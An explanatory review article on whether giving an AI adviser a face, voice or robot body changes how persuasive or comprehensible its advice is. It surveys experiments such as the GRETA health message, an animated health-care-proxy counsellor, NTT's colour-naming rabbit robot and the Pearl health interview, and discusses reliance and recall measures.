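# Whether giving an AI adviser a face or a body makes its advice more persuasive or easier to understand

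## What the experiments compare and what they measure

An AI adviser is a computer program that recommends something to a person, such as a meal, a route, or an answer to a quiz question. The recommendation can come as text on a screen, as a voice from a loudspeaker, or from a program with a visible body, which researchers call an embodied conversational agent. Some of these agents, called virtual agents, exist only on a screen or in virtual reality. Others are social robots, physical machines that converse through speech, gaze or gesture. Since the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether people follow the same advice more often, or understand it better, when a face or a robot delivers it.

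Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies and pointed out that most social robots do no physical work. They inform, entertain or assist by talking, which a virtual agent could often do for less money. Cost is therefore one reason to test whether a physical body makes a difference. The experiments test the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that a physical body measurably affects how a social interaction goes and how people perceive it.

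### From text to a robot in the room

The forms of delivery roughly build on one another. Text provides only words, which readers can take at their own pace and reread. A voice adds tone and rhythm, which hint at the speaker's age, sex and mood, but the listener has to keep up. An animated face or body adds lip movements, expressions, glances and gestures to the voice.

A robot on video is a real machine, but the user sees it on a flat screen. A co-present robot, one in the same room as the user, adds size, depth and the noise of its motors. It can also stand nearer or further away, and Deng and colleagues count distance, along with gaze and gesture, among the channels that a body provides. Mutlu (2020) argues in *The virtual and the physical* that the shared surroundings matter most. A screen character acts in a setting designed for it, while a robot sits among the user's own belongings,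 and the user expects it to deal with them.

Some systems fit between these forms. Mutlu mentions screen characters that refer to objects in the room, and characters that people meet through virtual or augmented reality. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) gave a voice assistant a body made only of sound. Its voice moved about the room, with the sounds of footsteps and pouring water.

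If a company tests a page of text against a robot in the room, and people follow the robot's advice more, the reason may be unclear. The robot differs from the page in voice, pace, face, size and novelty, and any of these could explain the result. Experimenters call such an extra difference a confound. Only a comparison between forms that differ in one feature, such as the same voice with and without a face, can isolate that feature's effect.

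In a series of experiments by Moreno, Mayer and colleagues (2001), students learned to design plants for different environments. Some heard explanations from an animated character, while others read the same explanations as on-screen text. Those with the character did better at solving new problems, but they had both a picture and a voice that the others lacked, so it would be easy to credit the wrong one. When the researchers varied the two separately, speech improved test scores and the picture made no difference, whether it showed a cartoon figure or a human face.

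Even similar forms of an adviser can differ in more than one way. *Botson* (2026) describes a test in which the same language model, GPT-4o, answered people through a voice alone or through a small robot. People rated the voice alone as more helpful, with an average of 4.33 against 2.83 for the robot. They also said the voice alone sounded more natural than the robot's speech, so the robot's low rating may have little to do with its body.

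The last comparison, between an agent on a screen and a robot in the room, is the most debated. A clean test uses the same robot in both conditions, as in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, where people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in front of them or on a live video feed. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works and found that robots in the room were more persuasive than the same robots on video or animated versions of them. People responded similarly to robots and virtual agents when both appeared on a screen. Li concluded that physical presence matters more than whether the agent is a robot or a virtual character.

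That survey looked at the direction of the effects but did not pool their sizes. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled effect sizes and found no significant difference between robots in the room and robots on screens or in virtual reality. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse persuasion. They analysed how humanlike people found the robot, how engaged people were, and social presence, the sense of being with another social being. Their social-presence estimate also comes from nine studies whose results vary widely, so it does not rule out sizeable effects in either direction. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers on that analysis, told Hindi (2026), in *Do robots need bodies?*, that physical presence may not matter for persuasive communication, but added that "we really do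 not know yet".

### Persuasion, trust and reliance

Persuasion here means a change in a person's attitude, intention or choice towards what the adviser recommends. Experimenters measure it by asking the same question before and after the advice, or by comparing people who received the advice in different forms. A more favourable attitude on a questionnaire is a weaker result than a different choice, because people often approve of things they still don't do.

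*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) separates what an agent says from how it conveys it. A body is part of the delivery, so a fair test of the body has to keep the words the same. Experimenters can do this easily with a recorded script. When a language model composes each reply, they can fix its instructions but not what each participant hears.

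Trust is the attitude that an adviser can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the advice. Reliance does not always reflect trust, because people may also rely on a system to save time or effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Results on whether a body increases trust ratings are mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites work that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In one of those studies, people's trust in the robot tended to grow over several sessions, which a single laboratory visit could not have shown.

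Reliance has three common measures. The simplest is acceptance, the share of the advice that ends up in the person's final answers. Acceptance also counts every case in which the person would have chosen the same option anyway. To remove those cases, an experimenter can collect an answer before the advice and another after it, and calculate the switch fraction: how often people abandon their first answer for the adviser's. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice,

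weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A person who first guesses 100, hears the adviser say 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Unlike the measures above, it distinguishes good advice from bad. Experimenters can measure it only with an adviser that makes mistakes, and many experiments use one that never does. Overtrust, the corresponding attitude, is trusting an adviser more than its reliability warrants.

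### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, people answer twenty questions, each with two options. The adviser recommends an option for each question and is right on 15 and wrong on 5. One group reads the advice as text, and the other hears it from a robot. A typical member of each group does as follows.

| | Text | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 15) | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 5) | 2 | 4 |
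| Acceptance | 14 of 20, or 70% | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Overreliance | 2 of 5, or 40% | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Questions answered correctly | 15 | 15 |

With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. A text user therefore scores 12 for accepting good advice and 3 for rejecting bad advice, a total of 15, while a robot user scores 14 + 1 = 15. The robot is far more influential when measured by acceptance, but the final score is the same because the robot user rejects less good advice and accepts more bad advice, and the two effects cancel. Someone who accepted all twenty recommendations without reading the questions would also score 15.

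The robot's extra influence helps users only if the adviser is right often enough. Suppose that, however accurate the adviser is, text users accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and robot users accept 93% and 80%. If the adviser were right on 18 questions out of 20, robot users would average about 17.2 correct answers and text users 15.6. If it were right on only 10, robot users would average about 11.3 and text users 14.

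Suppose participants also answered each question before seeing any advice, and everyone already agreed with the adviser on 11 of the 20. The advice could then change their minds only on the other nine. If nobody moved away from an answer that the adviser supported, text users switched on three of the nine (33%) and robot users on seven (78%). The agreement rates of 70% and 90% therefore understate the difference in influence.

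### Understanding, and the feeling of understanding

Comprehension is what someone correctly understands, recalls or can apply after the advice. The example above doesn't measure it, because a person can pick the recommended option without knowing why it is right. Measuring comprehension requires a test with right answers. A retention test measures how well the person remembers what the adviser said. A transfer test measures whether they can apply it to a new case, such as choosing the better of two unfamiliar food labels after advice about salt. Results on the two tests can differ. In the first two experiments by Moreno and colleagues, the talking character raised transfer scores and interest but not retention.

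Many studies measure understanding only by asking people how clear the advice was. These ratings are useful, since people may avoid an adviser that they find confusing, but they don't measure comprehension, because a fluent speaker can leave listeners sure of something they have misunderstood. The names of the scales can mislead. Cheng and colleagues report a measure called message understanding, which consists of people's own ratings of how well they and the agent understood each other. Ratings fell when footsteps and other sounds accompanied the voice, but nobody tested what the 24 participants had taken in. *If I Can See You* (2026) provides even less direct evidence, since it reports only that people interviewed about AI companions expected one with a body to be "more understandable".

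### Social partner or distraction

Researchers have long had two opposite expectations about the effect of giving a machine a body. The better-known one, called "computers are social actors", dates from work by the psychologist Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the early 1990s. It holds that when a machine gives cues that people recognise as social, they automatically treat it by the rules they use with other people, even though they know it is a machine. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* lists politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotyping among the responses found in early experiments. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that the reason is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive, so the brain never needed a separate way of reacting to lifeless things that behaved socially.

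In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People then rated the computer. The ten who answered on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, and the ten who answered on an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7.

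Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them. She also allows that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so were being polite in both rooms. Her experiment used a plain desktop with no face or voice, so it can't settle how people treat a talking robot. But it is evidence against the claim that the response is automatic in everyone and unaffected by experience. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory, in which people who spend enough time with such machines develop habits specific to those machines.

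If the theory holds for advisers, a body should make advice more persuasive. It supplies more social cues, so people should attend to the adviser as they would to a person and feel a little impolite turning down its recommendation. They should also understand the advice better, because people listen more closely to a person than to a machine. But politeness does not depend on whether the adviser is right, so people should also accept more of its wrong advice.

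The opposite expectation, that a body lowers comprehension, is based on the limits of working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at once. While users look at a moving face, they aren't looking at the diagram or label that the advice is about, and the effort they put into processing the face's expressions is not available for the content. On this account, comprehension falls most when the material is hard and the user cannot slow it down.

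Both processes could operate at once, and in teaching they seem nearly to cancel out. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 37 comparisons from 24 studies of lessons with and without an on-screen teacher, some animated and some human. The teacher reduced the mental load that learners reported by about 0.05 standard deviations. The printed interval, −0.120 to −0.014, is not centred on that figure, which suggests that a sign was misprinted and that the result may not differ from zero. Individual comparisons ranged from a large reduction to a fairly large increase. Reported load is also a rating, not a test score. *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning* did use a test, and found that an on-screen agent lowered transfer and left retention unchanged.

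The effect of distraction on persuasion should depend on how the advice persuades. Vonschallen and colleagues summarise a standard theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in which people either weigh the arguments or, if they lack the motivation or ability to do so, rely on surface cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. If the advice rests on a good argument that takes effort to follow, a distracting body should make it less persuasive. If people are already relying on surface cues, the body adds another, so they may follow the advice more readily while understanding less of it.

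## A healthy-eating message given as text, as a voice and by an animated face

An early experiment on health advice gave some support to both expectations. People liked an animated adviser but remembered less of what it told them. In *Evaluating a realistic agent in an advice-giving task* (2005), Berry, Butler and de Rosis presented one message about healthy eating in four forms. The first was GRETA, an animated character that de Rosis had helped to develop, with a woman's face that moves its lips and changes expression as it speaks. The others were a human actor matched to GRETA, GRETA's voice alone, and plain text. The message was positively framed, describing the benefits of eating well but not the risks of eating badly.

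The versions of GRETA with a face and with only a voice use the same speech, so any difference between them comes from the face. Comparing them with the actor helps show whether a drawback applies to faces in general or only to animated ones.

People rated GRETA as more helpful and likable, but those who watched it remembered the least, so a health service that relied only on people's preferences would have chosen the least instructive version. Berry and colleagues called this a persuasion task, but the findings they emphasise are about ratings and memory, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether GRETA changed anyone's attitude to food.

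Other researchers have found a similar gap between what people say about an agent and what they do. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism of human-like faces*, surveyed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a visible agent, and pooled the results of 25. The agent had a larger effect on questionnaire and interview answers than on task performance and memory. The overall effect was small. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in results, or roughly a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. In an information-giving task by Theune, ten Ham and Heuvelman, older adults strongly preferred a human presenter to an animated one but performed about equally well with either. In a later health interview, people liked the robot but had poorer recall with it.

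### Expressions that fit the words

Berry and colleagues also made versions of GRETA with extra emotional expressions that either fitted the message or clashed with it. For example, a smile at the news that vegetables protect the heart would fit, and a look of sorrow would clash. When the expressions fitted, the memory disadvantage disappeared.

One possible reason is that viewers read facial expressions automatically. If the face looks sad while the words are cheerful, reconciling the two messages takes up working memory that viewers need for the advice. A fitting expression repeats what the words convey and takes little effort to process. This explanation agrees with the learning theories that Marx and König (2025) cite in *Comparing the effectiveness of animated videos and talking‐head videos in science communication*. According to those theories, a video's success in conveying knowledge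 depends on how well its sound and picture correspond.

Fitting expressions might also work as emphasis, since a speaker who brightens at the main point shows listeners which sentence to remember. The face would then still distract people, but the emphasis would make up for it. The memory result fits either explanation, but the two lead to different advice for designers. A well-animated face does no harm if fitting expressions remove the distraction, but if they only compensate for it, a voice that stressed the same points without a face might do better.

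More recent work on expression has mostly measured feelings. In *Virtual humans’ facial expressions, gestures, and voices impact user empathy* (Broadbent, Yang and colleagues, 2026), virtual humans told AI-generated stories. Listeners who thought the animation and voice suited the story better also reported more empathy. The empathy could have caused the higher ratings, because people moved by a story may judge its delivery more kindly. *The Effect of Design Features on Relationship Quality with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Loveys, Sebaratnam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 43 papers, one of which tested a virtual nutrition coach on 50 people. Participants found the coach more caring when its face and voice showed emotion, but they did not feel better supported.

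### Is the face a distraction?

The simplest form of the distraction account holds that any moving face draws attention away from the words. Corston and Colman (1997), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, had already found evidence for this without any animation. They gave 108 students a health warning as a video of a person talking, an audio recording or a printed transcript, all with identical wording. The students then recalled what they could and answered questions with cues. Those who watched the video remembered significantly less than either other group, on two separate measures and a combined one.

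The picture in the video probably caused its viewers to remember less than the readers did. The recording differed from the video only in having no picture, and its listeners remembered as much as the readers. Those listeners could not set their own pace either, so pacing is unlikely to explain why the video did worse than print.

GRETA's results complicate this account. If the amount of movement were what mattered, adding expressions to the face should have made memory worse even when they fitted the message, but it didn't. A better version of the account is that a face distracts viewers when they have to work out why it is there. This would also explain why the animated GRETA did worse than the human actor, whose expressions presumably followed the meaning of the words. It doesn't explain why a real person's face lowered recall in Corston and Colman's study, unless that speaker's expressions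 added little to the warning.

A face does not always lower scores either, since the picture of the character made no difference to learning in the plant-design lessons by Moreno and colleagues. Evidence that a face improves memory for health advice is harder to find. In *Memory for health information*, Stacey, Atkin and colleagues (2024) concluded that plain text websites may convey health information as well as edited videos do, for adults of all ages and for people with hearing aids.

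### Twelve versions of a health counsellor

If a face can draw attention from a message, it might also make the message less persuasive. Timothy Bickmore's group at Northeastern University in Boston unexpectedly got a result like this. For *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion* (Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues, 2020), the group built an on-screen counsellor that urged people to appoint a health care proxy, someone who makes medical decisions for a person who no longer can. The group developed the script with a physician, and a trained health counsellor performed it on video. Every version of the on-screen counsellor used the same script.

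The researchers varied the agent's movement, voice and drawing style:

- **Movement.** A static version moved only its lips. A second version used gestures and shifts of posture from a ready-made library, the most common method for such agents. For the third, an animator copied the counsellor's movements from the video by hand.
- **Voice.** The agent spoke either with the counsellor's recorded voice or with a synthetic one.
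- **Drawing style.** The agent looked either realistic or like a cartoon.

The study combined three kinds of movement, two voices and two styles to make twelve versions of the agent, and each participant met one. The 305 participants, aged 19 to 73, came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They talked with the agent for about ten minutes, choosing their replies from a menu. At the beginning and the end, the agent asked them to rate on a ten-point scale how strongly they intended to obtain a proxy. The change between the two answers measured persuasion.

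Average intention rose from 7.35 to 7.88, and most of the rise came from people who saw the static agent. The table gives the average for each kind of movement and each voice. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference. The scales vary, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| | Static | Library gestures | Hand-animated | Synthetic voice | Recorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
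| Change in intention | +1.35 | −0.04 | +0.41 | – | – |
| Trust in the agent | – | – | – | 5.98 | 6.44 |
| Credibility of the information | 5.38 | 5.86 | – | 5.48 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 4.44 | 4.96 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 5.13 |
| Suitability for the job | 4.61 | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.98 | 5.50 |
| Quality of the movement | 2.91 | 3.52 | 4.18 | 3.17 | 3.96 |

The static agent persuaded people most, though they were least satisfied with it. The recorded voice raised trust and made the same movements seem more natural, but it had no significant effect on persuasion. Hand animation made the synthetic voice sound better to people, who rated it 3.92, compared with 3.08 on the static agent. The drawing style made little difference. People did not find the realistic version more realistic, and they thought the cartoon slightly better suited to the job.

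Trust and persuasion were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.007, so choosing the most trusted version would not have made the message more persuasive. Two earlier experiments had similar results. Parmar and colleagues cite one that found no evidence that a synthetic voice was less persuasive than a human one, even though listeners preferred the human voice. *The doctor’s digital double* cites another in which people found an animated character eerier and less attractive than its real counterpart but were no less willing to follow its advice.

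Parmar and colleagues suggest that, in a short conversation full of facts, gestures distracted people from the information they needed for their decision. They also note that the hand-animated agent was more persuasive than the one with library gestures, which fits this explanation because natural movement should distract less.

Berry and colleagues' work suggests another reason for that second difference, which is that the animator's gestures fitted the words more closely. When the counsellor contrasted two things, for instance, the library's gesture showed only a contrast, while the animator's also showed that one was lower than the other. But fit cannot explain the whole result, because the static agent made no gestures and was still the most persuasive.

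The researchers had expected matching levels of realism in the voice, movement and drawing style to matter, so that a crude voice would go best with crude animation. They found few such combined effects, and concluded that designers should generally use the best quality available for each, but reduce movement when persuasion is critical. This does not contradict the result with GRETA, where the match was between the emotion on the face and the meaning of the words.

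The persuasion result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The gap between the static agent and the one with library gestures is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, twice the average effect that Yee and colleagues found for adding a face. They also found that making an agent move more realistically has less effect than adding one. The reported statistics imply that the persuasion analysis included only about 233 of the 305 participants, and the paper does not explain why. Participants' intentions were also high to begin with, so a group that started higher had less room to rise. The analysis adjusted for computer literacy, but the researchers do not report adjusting for participants' initial intentions.

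Most participants probably had no immediate need for a proxy, and nobody checked whether they later appointed one. Even the static agent had a face with moving lips, so the experiment provides evidence only about gesture and posture, not about whether text or a voice alone would have been more persuasive.

### What recall shows about understanding

People can't follow health advice they have forgotten. According to a 2003 review in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, which the health-information forum HIFA quotes, patients immediately forget 40–80% of medical information, and almost half of what they do remember is wrong. A recall test should therefore count errors as well as correct items, or a confident listener with many false memories will seem to have learned a lot.

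The same review describes a model in which memory and understanding separately affect whether patients follow their treatment. Someone might remember that they should eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day without knowing whether potatoes count, and so pass a retention test but fail a transfer test. People retained less of the message when GRETA gave it, which probably limited what they could do with it, but this result does not measure how well they understood what they retained.

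Parmar and colleagues also did not test what participants understood, so they could not check their explanation that gestures made the counsellor less persuasive by interfering with comprehension. If this explanation is right, people who met the static agent should have understood more about health care proxies, and those who understood more should have changed their intentions more. A short quiz after each conversation, with some questions about unfamiliar cases, would have let the researchers check both predictions.

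Asking people how well they did can't replace such a quiz, because they can misjudge their own performance. Parmar and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people used an interface with a wholly synthetic voice and others used one that mixed synthetic and recorded speech. Those who heard only the synthetic voice performed the task significantly better, but those who heard the mixture thought more highly of their own performance.

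## Colour names recommended by a small robot and by its on-screen copy

People hearing advice about healthy eating or health care proxies have little to look at except the adviser. But much everyday advice is about something they can see, such as a shirt on a rack or a product on a web page, and an adviser with a body can face it and point to it. If Mutlu is right that a robot's main advantage is that it shares the user's surroundings, a robot should be more persuasive about the shirt than about the product on the web page. Researchers at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, tested a similar idea with colours.

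In their first comparison, *Evaluation of Communication with Robot and Agent*, Yamato, Shinozawa and colleagues (2001) had a rabbit on a computer screen and a small rabbit robot recommend names for colours. According to a summary by Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, the screen rabbit influenced people's choices more, although people felt closer to the robot. The robot was also much larger than the screen rabbit, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because its size should have added to its influence if anything.

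For the next experiment, the group made the robot and the screen character about the same height and varied where the colours appeared. They published the comparison in a 2005 journal article. *Effect of Robot and Screen Agent Recommendations on Human Decision-Making* (Shinozawa and Yamato, 2007) describes this experiment and a follow-up on the robot's gaze.

### Thirty colours with two names each

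The robot looked like a rabbit and was 30 cm tall. The screen character looked like the robot, spoke with the same synthetic voice and had a similar set of 27 gestures, including pointing, nodding and blinking.

In one setting, a computer monitor showed each colour with its two possible names, and participants clicked on a name. For the other setting, the researchers built a machine that presented printed colour plates, and a box that displayed the names next to buttons. Most of the colours and names, such as vermilion and carmine, were unfamiliar to ordinary people. The researchers told participants that there were no correct answers and that they should go by their own feeling.

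The adviser seemed to be asleep until the participant pressed a button, when it woke up and introduced itself. It then went through the thirty colours, recommending one name for each. It phrased its recommendations as opinions, such as "I think it's vermilion", because the researchers did not want people to take it for an expert. If the participant chose the recommended name, the adviser nodded and made a positive comment. Otherwise it bowed, slowly shook its head and made a negative comment.

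The experiment had 178 people in six groups of 27 to 31. In each setting, one group met the robot, another met the screen character, and a third had no adviser. The researchers measured how often each person chose the recommended names. The groups without an adviser chose between the same names, which provided a baseline for how often people would pick the recommended name anyway.

### The better adviser depended on the setting

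When the colours were shown on the monitor, people advised by the on-screen character chose the recommended names significantly more often than people with no adviser. If the character had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 4.3% (p = 0.043). The group advised by the robot did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

With printed plates, people advised by the robot chose the recommended names more often than people with no adviser (p = 0.003) or people advised by the screen character (p = 0.042). The screen character had no significant effect.

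Shinozawa and Yamato conclude that an adviser is more influential when it shares the same kind of space as the object under discussion. They suggest that people quickly work out what surroundings their partner belongs to and use this to interpret its behaviour. The on-screen character appeared on the same monitor as the colour and the names, while the robot was a physical object like the plates.

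This account is right only if the robot's advantage over the screen character changes with the setting, which statisticians call an interaction. Shinozawa and Yamato analysed the two settings separately and reported no test of the interaction. Separate analyses can't replace that test, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be almost the same size. On the monitor, for example, only the screen character had a significant effect, but the difference between the character and the robot was not significant.

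The published statistics allow a rough check. The researchers used Scheffé's method, which adjusts for making several comparisons. With three groups, it gives

p = (1 + t²/ν)^(−ν/2),

where t is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and ν is the total number of people in the three groups minus three. For the screen character on the monitor, p = 0.043 and ν = 87, so t is about 2.55. With 30 people in each group, this is a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The other p-values, together with the overall test for each setting, give the remaining differences. Two values fit the robot's results on the monitor equally well.

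| Difference in standard deviations | Colours on a monitor | Colours on plates |
|---|---|---|
| Screen character minus no adviser | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Robot minus no adviser | 0.19 or 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Robot minus screen character | −0.47 or −0.19 | 0.68 |

The robot's advantage over the screen character was therefore 0.87 or 1.15 standard deviations greater with plates than on the monitor, with a standard error of about 0.37. A test of the interaction would probably have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 or lower. This calculation assumes that people's choices varied about equally in the two settings. It doesn't show whether the plates helped the robot or hindered the screen character, because each change on its own could be due to chance.

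This result qualifies Li's conclusion that robots in the room are generally more persuasive than agents on a screen. Esterwood and colleagues argue that researchers should now look for contexts where a physical robot makes a difference. The location of the object is a good candidate.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Another possible explanation is that the robot pointed more clearly at the plates. Shinozawa and Yamato reject this because the robot could point just as well at the monitor, which is also an object in the room. Their argument doesn't apply to the screen character, which had to point from a flat picture to a plate outside it. But each question concerned a single colour, so people hardly needed help finding it. Pointing probably matters more when an agent explains a diagram with many parts.

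Alternatively, people may follow the adviser that is easiest to see while they choose. The screen character was in the same frame as the names, while people had to look away from the monitor to see the robot. This could explain the monitor results even if a shared kind of space has no effect. It explains the plate results less well, because both advisers were then separate from the colours and the buttons. Putting the character on a second monitor beside the first would help distinguish the two explanations, since the character would still be on a screen but no longer in the same frame as the colours.

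The settings also differed in how people answered and how the colours looked, but these differences applied to both advisers, so they can't easily explain the reversal. A more serious weakness is that Shinozawa and Yamato describe the six groups as separate experiments and do not mention assigning people to them at random, so some of the differences in results could come from who was in each group.

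The experiment also had no group that heard the voice alone, so it can show that one body was more influential than another, but not that either made a spoken recommendation more influential. A voice from a loudspeaker might have influenced people as much as the character on the monitor did.

In *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, Kidd and Breazeal (2004) asked 32 people to move coloured wooden blocks at the request of a robot, an animated copy of it and a person. Participants could see only a pair of eyes behind a slot in each case. They rated the robot as more credible and more informative than the animated copy, as the shared-space account would predict for blocks on a table. But the robot might have had the same advantage with blocks on a screen, which the researchers did not test.

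Kidd and Breazeal's second experiment fits the account less well. They showed 82 people either a robot across the table or a live picture of it on a television, and concluded that people reacted similarly to both. This suggests that people respond to a robot because it is real, even when it is in another room. However, half of the participants only listened to the robot read a lesson and then answered its questions, so their task involved no object that the robot could be near.

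### A robot that looks at the listener

A portrait seems to look at viewers wherever they stand, and so does a screen character that faces forward. A robot does not, because people easily notice when a solid head is turned slightly away from them. The NTT group had therefore programmed the rabbit to track each participant's head, and the follow-up tested whether this mattered.

The researchers ran the plate task with thirty new people and a rabbit that always made the same movements, wherever the person's head was. They also tried a robot built at MIT, a head and neck with cameras in its eyes. Fourteen people met this robot with tracking and fourteen without.

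Both robots influenced choices significantly compared with no adviser when they tracked the user (p = 0.003 for the rabbit and 0.015 for the head), but neither did without tracking. Shinozawa, Naya and colleagues (2004) reported the same pattern in an experiment with 118 people in *Effect of robot's tracking users on human decision making*. They also measured higher physiological arousal when the robot tracked the person's face.

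The researchers compared each version of the robot with no adviser. As in the main experiment, they did not report a significant difference between the versions with and without tracking, which is the most important comparison. Scheffé's formula implies that the rabbit without tracking shifted choices by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, against 0.9 with tracking. For the head robot, a group of fourteen had to differ from the group without an adviser by about 0.8 standard deviations for the result to be significant, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

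The two rabbit groups may also have differed in age. The chapter lists no new group for the rabbit with tracking, so its results apparently come from the main experiment, whose participants were 26 years old on average. The people who met the rabbit without tracking were 21 on average.

To find out how tracking might work, the researchers measured mutual gaze, the share of time when the robot and the person were looking at each other's faces. An experimenter judged this from video recordings. Mutual gaze was significantly more common with tracking (p = 0.018). The reported statistics suggest that this comparison covered only the people who met the head robot.

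Shinozawa and Yamato infer that people need to feel looked at before a robot can change their decisions, but the gaze measure does not establish this. A robot that follows someone's face points at it more of the time, so mutual gaze can rise even if the person looks at the robot no more than before. The researchers also acknowledge that the amount of mutual gaze did not always correspond to the robot's influence. Asking people whether they felt looked at would have tested the idea more directly.

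The group had asked about this feeling in an earlier experiment, reported in *Robots as New Media* (Shinozawa, Reeves and colleagues, 2002). A robot, either in the room or on live video, recommended answers to questions about kitchen knives, nutrition and reading. Among the 36 Japanese participants, those with the robot in the room felt more closely watched (18.3 against 15.1 on the researchers' scale). Among the 36 Americans, those who saw it on video did (19.6 against 15.1). If feeling watched is what makes a robot influential, the effect of its presence in the colour experiments, which took place in Japan, might be different in other countries.

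Head tracking can't explain why the rabbit robot did better than the screen character with plates but not with colours on the monitor. In the main experiment, the robot followed people's heads in both settings, yet its effect with colours on the monitor was not significant.

### Influence without right answers

A task with no correct answers is a good way to isolate influence, because people who knew more about colours had no right answer to defend. The adviser also gave no reasons for its recommendations. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, people therefore had no arguments to weigh and could rely only on cues such as the adviser's manner. The task measured people's choices as well as their ratings.

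The adviser's reactions make those choices harder to interpret. People who rejected a recommendation saw the adviser bow and shake its head, and they could avoid seeing this again by agreeing on later questions. The higher match rates could therefore reflect politeness, which the "computers are social actors" theory predicts, as well as real changes of opinion about the colours. Having people name the same colours again in private, without the adviser, would have shown whether the influence lasted.

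Shinozawa and Yamato had advertising in mind, where the adviser aims to change what people choose, so the match rate is the right measure for their purpose. But people risk nothing when they choose a name for an unfamiliar colour, and they probably have weak preferences about it. They may be harder to persuade when they are spending money or making decisions about their health.

When advice can be right or wrong, the match rate measures only how often people accept it. The researchers could have measured overreliance by including some familiar colours and having the adviser recommend the wrong names for them.

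## A health interview with a screen character, a robot on video and a robot in the room

The colour experiments measured what people chose but not what they remembered. Powers and colleagues measured liking, influence and memory in one experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They wanted to know whether researchers could study people's reactions to robots by using screen characters, which are cheaper and easier to maintain. The 113 participants discussed their health with a virtual agent, with a robot on video, or with the same robot in the room. People rated the robot in the room highest but remembered the least of what it told them.

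### Four ways to meet the interviewer

The robot, called Pearl, was 135 cm tall and had moving eyebrows, eyelids, eyes and lips. The researchers modelled the virtual agent on it. They randomly assigned people to four conditions. Nineteen people saw the agent on a computer monitor, and 19 saw it projected onto a large screen. Another 38 saw the robot live on the large screen while it stood in a different room, and 37 sat about a metre away from it.

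Comparing the two robot conditions tests the effect of physical presence, while comparing the screen character with the robot on video tests whether people care that the body on the screen belongs to a real machine.

Head size can't explain why people preferred the robot, although the researchers had expected size to matter too, since larger people and larger displays tend to have more influence. The projected agent's head was 41 cm tall, about twice the height of the robot's. The agent on the monitor had a smaller head, but people sat so close that it filled slightly more of their view than the robot's did.

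The conversation took 10 to 15 minutes. The interviewer spoke aloud, and people typed their replies. It asked about exercise, diet, weight and flossing, and some sensitive questions, such as whether the person had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings. People then filled in a long questionnaire next to a bowl of candy bars and health bars. The experimenter invited them to eat as many as they liked, and the researchers later counted what was missing.

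### Higher ratings without a clear change in behaviour

The table gives each condition's average result on every measure except memory. The ratings come from the questionnaire, and the last row is the average number of words people wrote about their own bad behaviour.

| | Agent on monitor | Agent projected | Robot on video | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
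| Competent | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Responsive | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.37 | 4.91 |
| Helpful, useful and enjoyable | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Sense of presence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Lifelike | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Minutes in conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Words of disclosure | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |

People trusted the robot in the room more than the agent on the monitor, by about 0.7 standard deviations judging from the standard errors. Powers and colleagues did not report a separate test for trust. They tested six personality traits together and found that people rated the robots above the agents, and the robot in the room above the one on video. People also found the robot's advice more useful, but the researchers combined this rating with ratings of helpfulness and enjoyment, so some of the difference may reflect a more entertaining conversation.

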